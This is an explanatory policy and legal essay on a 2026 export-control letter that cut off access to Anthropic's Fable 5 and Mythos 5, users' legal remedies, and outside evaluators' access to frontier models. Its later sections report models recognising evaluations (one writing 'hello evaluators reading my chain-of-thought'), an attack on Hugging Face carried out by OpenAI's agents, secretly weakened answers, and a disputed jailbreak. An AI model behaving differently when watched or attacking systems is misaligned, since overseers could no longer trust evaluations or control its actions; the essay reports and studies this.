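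A commentary in Semafor suggested a more innocent explanation for the secrecy, that the government did not yet have much of a method to hide. In August an official declined to share the framework but described it as unclassified. But in October the government told Protect Democracy that releasing the withheld information could cause "grave damage to national security". When asked for the legal authority behind the framework, it pointed to a draft executive order from May and withheld that too. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds for secrecy by 6 November.

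### The law behind the letter

The letter to Anthropic did cite legal authority. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Commerce had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

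The procedure also avoids a check inside the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler told the House committee that they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. The June letter had no interagency review.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter relied on. One of them, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, deals with military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter's restrictions applied to foreign nationals from every country, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would serve. It is hard to see how this provision could cover, for example, a Canadian who develops software for lawyers.

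The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and that description fits a frontier model better. But Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic exports the model when it lets a foreigner use it.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Sending a controlled item out of the United States is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas hands controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats it as an export to India. The June letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals inside the country.

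Giving a foreign employee the model's weights would probably count as a release, since the weights are the technology itself. An order limited to the weights would therefore have had the firmest legal basis, but it would not have affected ordinary users of a hosted model. Rozenshtein adds that such an order might have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problem that worried the government.

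Commerce had also weakened its own position on model weights. The Biden administration had added them to the control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. Reddie describes the control as still in place but unenforced.

An ordinary user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but does not see the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review compares this with two things that BIS does not treat as a release. The first is cloud computing, which BIS classifies as a service outside the regulations. A foreign firm that rents time on an American computer receives the results of its calculations, but not the technology inside the machine. The second is potential access to technology, which BIS explained in 2016 is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

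The other comparison is with object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code. A foreign national in the United States may thus receive an entire working program, which is much more than a Fable 5 user receives, without a deemed export.

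Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal more than an ordinary program's output, because a foreign lab can use them for distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that this is only a possibility, like working backwards from object code, and that a possibility is not a release. Anthropic's complaint that DeepSeek and other foreign labs have already extracted capabilities this way weakens that response. But distillation requires systematic, large-scale querying. It could justify action against a lab that does this, but it does not explain why one question from one foreign customer would transfer the model.

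Rozenshtein offers Commerce a way around the problem of release. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a foreign user got instructions for building such software from Fable 5, the instructions might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released them to the user. This theory works well for an answer that contains a usable attack, but not for an answer about an ordinary problem such as a stray scrollbar.

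To justify a ban on all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones, so the dispute about the jailbreak matters legally as well as politically. Another difficulty, raised in Harvard Law Review, is that the letter named the two models but did not mention outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone develop. Answers that nobody has requested yet are also only potential access.

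Anthropic would have had another possible defense for Fable 5, because Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software that is already widely disseminated. The exemption is an awkward fit, since the company never published the model's weights. But if Commerce insisted that giving people access to a model amounts to releasing it, Anthropic could answer that it had already released Fable 5 to anyone willing to pay. It could not make this argument for Mythos 5, because access to that model was restricted.

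The government might have done better with sanctions law, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury Department uses that act to restrict transactions with foreigners, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the act's Berman Amendment bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a model that answers in text arguably supplies them, as Legion contends in its lawsuit. The Export Control Reform Act has no such exemption, but it gives Commerce less power over services than Treasury has, and Commerce cannot simply use another statute to get that power.

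Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein considered the government's legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review, which had seen the text, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". This more cautious view fits the letter better, because Commerce has a good case for controlling weights and a possible one for controlling particular answers, but based its ban on neither.

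In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would no longer have to show that answering a prompt releases anything. It would still have to bring the model itself under export controls, by listing it or by sending another letter.

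Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that current law does not clearly cover remote access, although legislators also pass bills to confirm powers that an agency may already have. The vote did not make the bill law. Modern Action, which tracks legislation, still listed H.R. 2683 as a bill in *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, after Commerce had lifted the controls.

### A license by another name

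Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it, though he accepts that no single step did so. By August, the administration was influencing what standards a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could have it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

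The complaint comes from free-market advocates as well as the left. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, for example, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The news site Transformer called the June action the worst version of licensing, because it came after the model's release and was not based on any agreed threshold for danger.

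A normal licensing system tells applicants what they need to show. De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption long specified the key lengths that triggered control, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. A company could work out its obligations without learning anything classified. Under the AI framework, a developer cannot predict whether its model will be covered. The delay to GPT-5.6 also left it unclear when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension and what happens when they run out. De Mooy also found no route of appeal.

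Supporters see the June order as a more modest step. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* argues that it formalized something companies were already doing, citing OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. This description is fair, since Glasswing and OpenAI's program both came before the order. But it does not explain the letter of 12 June, which overrode a company's decision about who could use its model.

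The White House is right that no law requires a developer to obtain its approval. But a company that skips the review risks a letter that can stop sales the same evening, and a court might take months to decide whether the letter was lawful. De Mooy suspects that companies have calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. As long as they think so, the government can delay a release without proving that it has the power to forbid one.

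This pressure works only on developers that stand to lose something by defying the US government and that host their models, so they can shut off access. The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist as saying that the framework was never the right tool for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

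## Can a user go to court to get a model?

A customer who loses access to a model can sue the company that withdrew it, or the government if officials forced the withdrawal. In the United States, a suit against the company will rarely bring more than a refund. The arguments against the government are stronger, but no court has ruled on them in a case about a frontier model.

### What a subscription promises

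American businesses are generally free to decide what they sell and to whom. Civil rights laws forbid them to turn customers away for reasons such as race or religion, but no statute requires an AI company to offer its best model to the public. The company has to provide a model to a customer only if it has promised to do so.

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how little companies promise. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm style protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Altman said the company would give plenty of notice if it ever retired the model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model as planned.

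OpenAI's terms of use at the time allowed it to discontinue its services if it gave notice and refunded customers for any services they had paid for but not used. GPT-4o's users probably could not claim a refund, because their ChatGPT subscriptions continued with newer models. Anthropic's consumer terms also let it change, suspend or discontinue its services, but its policy is to give developers who pay for API access at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

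A customer who proved a breach of contract would probably still not get the model back. American courts normally award money for a broken contract, and order a seller to perform only when money would be inadequate. OpenAI's terms also cap what a customer can recover at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that comes to $240. In a case like the June shutdown, the company would also have a defense, because contract law generally excuses a seller when a government order prevents delivery.

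### Refunds, misleading claims and common carriers

Consumer law can override a company's terms, but it mostly governs what the company tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, and state laws let consumers sue over them. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. A company that sold annual plans by advertising a model it was about to withdraw would be vulnerable to such a lawsuit. GPT-4o's users had a weaker case. Two weeks is arguably not the "plenty of notice" Altman mentioned, but a plaintiff would have to show that his remark persuaded them to keep paying and cost them money.

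The AI researchers who objected to Fable 5 in June had a better complaint, since Anthropic had disclosed in the model's long technical documentation that some answers were secretly weakened. The FTC has long maintained that fine print does not cure a misleading impression. But a company could satisfy the law by putting the warning where customers would see it, while still weakening the answers.

European consumers have stronger rights. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company may change a service during a contract only if the contract gives a valid reason. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the customer, the customer may cancel within 30 days and get a refund for the remaining period. The company can avoid this by letting the customer keep the old version. A European subscriber who wanted GPT-4o back could argue for the right to cancel,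 but the directive did not require OpenAI to keep the model running.

A duty to supply could come from common-carrier law, which requires businesses such as railways and telephone companies to serve everyone on reasonable terms. Courts ask whether a business offers to serve everyone alike and, in communications, whether it carries its customers' messages unchanged. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is a poor fit. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even broadband providers fall outside the common-carrier rules of the Communications Act, because they offer an "information service". Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2021 that legislatures might treat digital platforms as common carriers. They could presumably try the same with AI, but Congress has not.

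Common-carrier status would not have kept Fable 5 running in June anyway, because a carrier's duty to serve everyone does not extend to shipments that export law forbids. FedEx, a common carrier, sued the Commerce Department because it could not inspect some 15 million packages a day for controlled goods. Judge John Bates (2020), in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al*, dismissed the suit and found it reasonable to hold FedEx liable even for violations it did not know about.

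### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion, the San Jose company with developers in Canada, makes software that helps attorneys draft documents and manage cases. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026, eleven days after the Commerce Department's letter. The Star lists Commerce Secretary Lutnick among the defendants. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped officials from enforcing the order while the case continued.

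The "contractual right" that Legion asserted did not bind the government, but it helped Legion get into court. A plaintiff in a federal court must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. Many people wanted Fable 5 in June, but Legion had paid for it and built a product around it. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion tried to show the government had caused the loss by stating in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". That statement would also have made it awkward for Legion to sue Anthropic later.

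A court deciding on a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win and whether waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. It also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Legion therefore called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that AI advances so fast that a company could never catch up after a suspension. This is plausible for a small software company, but Anthropic had left its older models running, so Legion would have had to explain why those could not keep it in business for a few months.

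MLex lists three statutes among Legion's grounds. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act because no existing export category covered access to a model hosted in the cloud. It also invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and its exemption for informational materials. Harvard Law Review describes the letter as resting on export control law, so Legion presumably included this argument to stop the government from using the emergency powers act instead. The third statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, lets courts strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or skip required steps.

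The third ground faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. When FedEx sued, the Commerce Department argued that this exemption barred courts from hearing such challenges at all. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in 2022 and allowed plaintiffs to argue that the department had exceeded its powers, but only if they could show a clear violation of the statute. Legion would have had to meet that standard. A court could have found the June letter's reasoning weak and still upheld the letter, because a doubtful reading of a statute is not always a clear violation.

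The court never reached these questions. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, Fable 5 returned the next day, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer of Spencer Fane, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in her firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

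Legion might have been able to continue its suit. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot once the government withdraws the rule in dispute. Judge Robert Pitman did so in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) after the State Department stopped regulating computer files for 3D-printed guns. Courts make an exception when a defendant stops only because it was sued and could start again. Pitman did not apply the exception, because the State Department had issued its new rule ten months before the plaintiffs added it to the suit. Commerce, by contrast, withdrew its controls by letter during the case and reserved the right to reimpose them. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back on. But Legion had its model back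 by July, and continuing would have meant paying legal fees to settle a question for others.

### A right to receive information

A constitutional claim would avoid some of these difficulties, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring such claims. The most promising claim relies on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech.

The Supreme Court has held that freedom of speech protects listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required people to return a card requesting foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda before the Post Office would deliver it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court ruled for a man whom Georgia had prosecuted for keeping obscene films at home, and recognized a right to receive information and ideas regardless of their social worth.

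Neither Lamont nor Stanley gave anyone a right to be supplied. Lamont's correspondents had already posted the mail, and Stanley already had the films. In 1976 the Court said explicitly that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker. Fable 5's users could meet this condition in June because Anthropic wanted to keep serving them. GPT-4o's users lacked a willing speaker, and the First Amendment doesn't bind a private company in any case.

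*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) is less helpful to users. American professors had invited the Belgian Marxist economist Ernest Mandel to speak, and the government refused him entry. The Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because officials had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, which it declined to examine further. The government could argue that the June letter also concerned foreigners and national security. However, *Mandel* rests on the government's broad power over immigration, and an American who sends a prompt to an American company is not asking to bring anyone into the country. *Transborder Speech* (2018) finds that the Supreme Court under its last two chief justices has protected speech across borders less fully than it did when it decided *Lamont*. That change would matter more to Legion's developers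 in Canada than to its staff in San Jose.

Users who lose a model after a government *request*, as happened with GPT-5.6, would also have to prove that the government was responsible. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court threw the case out because the users had not shown that the pressure caused the removals, and because a listener needs a concrete connection to the speaker. A paying ChatGPT customer has that connection, and could show causation more easily because OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The customer would still need evidence that the request amounted to coercion, such as Kessler's remark to Congress about the tools he had for companies that did not cooperate.

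### Is a model speech?

The right to receive information helps a user only if a model, or what it produces, counts as speech. People who think it does often cite the encryption cases of the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government required him to get an export license before publishing the code. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a government order that stops expression before it happens. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent today.

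A second appeals court went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also accepted that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

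In February 2026 a third appeals court rejected *Junger*'s general rule in another case about files for 3D-printed guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people. The court held that code can be speech but that judges cannot assume it is, since code also makes machines do things. They must look at what kind of code it is, who uses it and how, what it is for, and what it communicates to anyone. Defense Distributed, the company that publishes the files, asks the Supreme Court in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) to restore *Junger*'s approach, under which a program's function matters only later, when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

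Model weights would probably fail the newer test. They are billions of numbers that nobody reads as a message, and their purpose is to make a computer run the model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This matters most to people who want to publish or download weights. Legion never received any of Fable 5's code, so its best argument would be about the model's answers.

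The leading case on whether a chatbot's answers are speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The case later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

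The free-speech organization FIRE calls Conway's approach unduly narrow in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). It also objects to her reliance on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a platform expresses anything when it leaves its decisions about content to an AI system. Barrett's question concerns the company's rights more than the user's. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, even though the model itself has no rights. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that a user is both speaker and listener, because the user's prompts shape every answer.

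These arguments are strongest when a model explains something in words. The February ruling drew on an older case in which a publisher escaped liability for errors in a book about mushrooms. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which resemble a compass more than a work of ideas. Fable 5's explanation of a point of copyright law is like the book. The scrollbar repair is more like the compass, as is a session in which the model finds a flaw and builds a working attack. The First Amendment claim is therefore weakest for finding and exploiting flaws, the capability that worried the government most.

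Courts will probably decide whether the First Amendment protects AI answers in suits like Garcia's, which seek compensation for harm. MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. A ruling that protects companies from such claims could also help users who want access, though a judge hearing a grieving parent's case has good reason to rule narrowly.

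### How hard would a court look?

If answers are speech, the outcome depends on how strictly a court examines the government's reasons. Courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979, however, a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court is more tolerant of licensing systems with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, it required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof there.

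The government would prefer the test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and some of TikTok's 170 million American users joined the company in challenging the law. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but found that Congress was concerned with China's access to users' data, not with what people said. It therefore asked only whether the law served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and upheld it unanimously.

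The June letter fits this precedent badly. The government's concern was the content of Fable 5's answers, because it feared what the model might tell people about attacking computers. Officials could reply that they were restricting a hacking tool, whatever it said. Even under the lighter test, a ban on every answer to every foreigner covers much harmless speech, and Commerce would again have to rely on the disputed jailbreak to explain why nothing narrower would work. The Court in the TikTok case could also defer to a statute that Congress had passed after long study, whereas Commerce had a letter that cited a rule about military intelligence.

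Judges are nevertheless slow to overrule the government on security. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2015), refused to suspend export rules on the gun files, and an appeals court affirmed. The law firm Stagg, P.C. (2017), told the Supreme Court that a judge had assumed an export restriction on its speech was unconstitutional and found that the restriction was causing irreparable harm, but denied an injunction because of national security. The gun-file litigation has now lasted eleven years, far longer than any frontier model stays current.

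Mark and Scher, who favor requiring government approval before companies release frontier models, believe such a system could survive a First Amendment challenge. They say an order classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. But they see required approval for a model's release, or for API access to it, as an administrative restraint, which courts accept if the procedure protects the applicant. They think Congress would have to pass a law first, because courts do not let agencies claim such important powers without clear authority.

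Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants people to bring First Amendment suits now. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his appeal in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, published while Fable 5 was still offline. Ball asks who outside the AI companies could sue, and which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using a frontier model are protected expression. He wants lawyers to find a better argument than the slogan "code is speech". He expects favorable rulings to leave room for the regulation he prefers, which supervises companies instead of individual models.

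Mowshowitz doubts that courts would block the government on a matter this serious. If they did, he predicts, officials would use whatever other tools they had. A government that could not control how people used a powerful model might stop companies from training one.

Ball disagrees with Mark and Scher less than it seems. The suits Ball wants would have their best chance against measures like the June letter, which had no specific statute behind it, no deadline and no hearing. Mark and Scher defend a system that Congress would create by statute, with deadlines and hearings. A user could win a suit against a measure like the letter and still lose one against that system.

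### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts read this clause as protecting certain fundamental rights, which the government may restrict only for very strong reasons. The clause also entitles people to a fair procedure before the government takes something that belongs to them.

*Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* shows how hard it is to establish a new fundamental right of access. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded a group that sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), claiming that terminally ill patients had a right to buy drugs that had passed the first phase of human testing but were not yet approved. A three-judge appeals panel sided with the group two to one in 2006. The full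 court reversed that decision eight to two the next year because it found no such right in the nation's history and traditions. The FDA therefore needed only a rational basis for its rule, and protecting patients from unsafe drugs was enough.

If a dying patient has no fundamental right to a drug that might save her, a software company can hardly have one to Fable 5. Bates reached a similar result for export rules in the FedEx case, holding that they imposed only economic burdens and easily passed the rational-basis test. A user who replies that a model, unlike a drug, provides information is repeating the First Amendment argument.

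The claim to a fair procedure is a little stronger. A customer with a paid contract has a form of property, though a weak one if the contract lets the company withdraw the model at will. The bigger problem is that the government acted against Anthropic rather than its customers. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials cut off public funding to a nursing home, and its residents demanded a hearing because they would have to move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Fable 5's customers were in much the same position. Anthropic could more plausibly have demanded a hearing, but it chose to negotiate.

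Congress eventually helped the patients by passing the Right to Try Act of 2018. It lets people with life-threatening illnesses use certain experimental drugs without the FDA's permission if they have exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a clinical trial. But it does not require manufacturers to supply the drugs. In Hohfeld's terms, the patients gained a liberty to use the drugs but no claim-right to receive them. Congress could similarly limit when officials may cut off access to an AI model, but users would still need a company willing to sell it.

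### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators have begun to limit how government can restrict computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, was the first such law. Under the act, any government restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. That is close to the strictest test in constitutional law. The act defines computing resources broadly enough to include AI software.

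The act would help a Montanan who runs an open-weight model at home if the state or a county tried to stop her. She would not have to prove that her model is speech, because the legislature has already decided that such a restriction needs a compelling reason. The act might also help a customer of a hosted model if Montana tried to ban the service.

The act would not have helped either of them against the June letter, because a state law cannot limit the powers of the federal government. It also places no duty on companies. Anthropic could refuse every customer in Montana, and OpenAI could retire GPT-4o there, without violating it.

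## Do researchers have a stronger claim than other users?

In the United States, a scientist has no more legal right to Fable 5 than Legion had. European law comes closer to recognizing a special claim for researchers. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for some outside evaluators to work inside their offices. The strength of a researcher's claim depends on why she wants the model. She may want to study the model itself, for example to learn whether it deceives its users, or to use it as a tool for other research, such as work on proteins or software flaws.

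A researcher who uses a model as a tool wants much the same things as other customers: the strongest version she can afford, with as few refusals as possible. Everyone holds the human right to share in scientific progress, so that right gives her no stronger claim than a lawyer or a programmer. But a researcher who studies the model itself often needs kinds of access that a customer would have no use for.

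### What studying a model requires

Under structured access, a company gives researchers the minimum access their work needs while keeping the model itself from spreading. For *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out what that minimum is. They found that lack of access to relevant models often limited research, and that needs varied widely by field. They recommended that companies build a special API for research.

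Someone looking for jailbreaks needs little more than the ordinary chat window and permission to try. Researchers measuring how much a model could help an attacker need a version without safeguards, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. Those studying how a model arrives at its answers need to see its internal calculations, and those studying when it developed an unwanted behavior need checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

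Evaluators have been getting more access over time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside testers early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. The testers included METR, an American nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deceptive behavior. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

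Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. Such a test could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how well a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

Another problem is that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In October Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors but more often wrote that it might be in a test. One output included "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident in the lower rate of misbehavior.

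### What European law provides

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no independent researcher has. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

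In Hohfeld's terms, Article 92 gives the Commission a power, and the developer acquires a duty when the Commission uses it. An expert appointed by the Commission benefits from that duty, but a scientist with her own research question cannot invoke the article. RUSI contrasts the Commission's powers, which rest on a published statute, with the American review, whose threshold is classified. It adds that AI companies are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is their regulator.

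The act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, deals with outside evaluators more directly. RUSI objects, mostly fairly, that the Code does not define the "appropriate access" it calls for. The Code lists some things evaluators should normally get, including free use of the most capable released models and of versions with the fewest safeguards. But it requires only "adequate" access for an "adequate" number of evaluators, and each company writes its own criteria for choosing them.

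Researchers who study social media have a stronger claim, because Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets them apply for data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, often the Irish one because many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure. Her project must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, and she must promise to publish the results free of charge.

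If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a binding request. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Article 40 also gives researchers a separate way to get data that are already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data.

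A similar law for AI could let a researcher apply to the AI Office for, say, two months' access to an early checkpoint of a named model and a version without its biology safeguards. The office would check her credentials and security. The company could object and offer narrower access, perhaps in a supervised room on its premises, but it would no longer make the final decision about who studied its model.

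Such a law would face difficulties that Article 40 does not. A model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, so the office would have to vet people at least as carefully as the companies' trusted access programs do. Each use of a frontier model also costs money, and the law would have to specify who pays. An American export control could still block access. The June letter forbade Anthropic to serve a French researcher in Paris, whatever European law might have required.

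### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, researchers who want this kind of access depend on what companies offer. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

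Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted and to list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know that they cannot fully check its conclusions.

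The access was still worth having, because the public could hardly have learned what METR found from someone with an ordinary subscription. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

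OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internals of models. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detailed terms.

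| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and evidence about risk, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
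| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during one very large training run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior; six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Publishes findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

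In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company for inviting credible partners without being forced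 to, but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. Because the program is voluntary, an evaluator who wants more access can complain publicly but cannot compel OpenAI to grant it.

### Testing without an invitation

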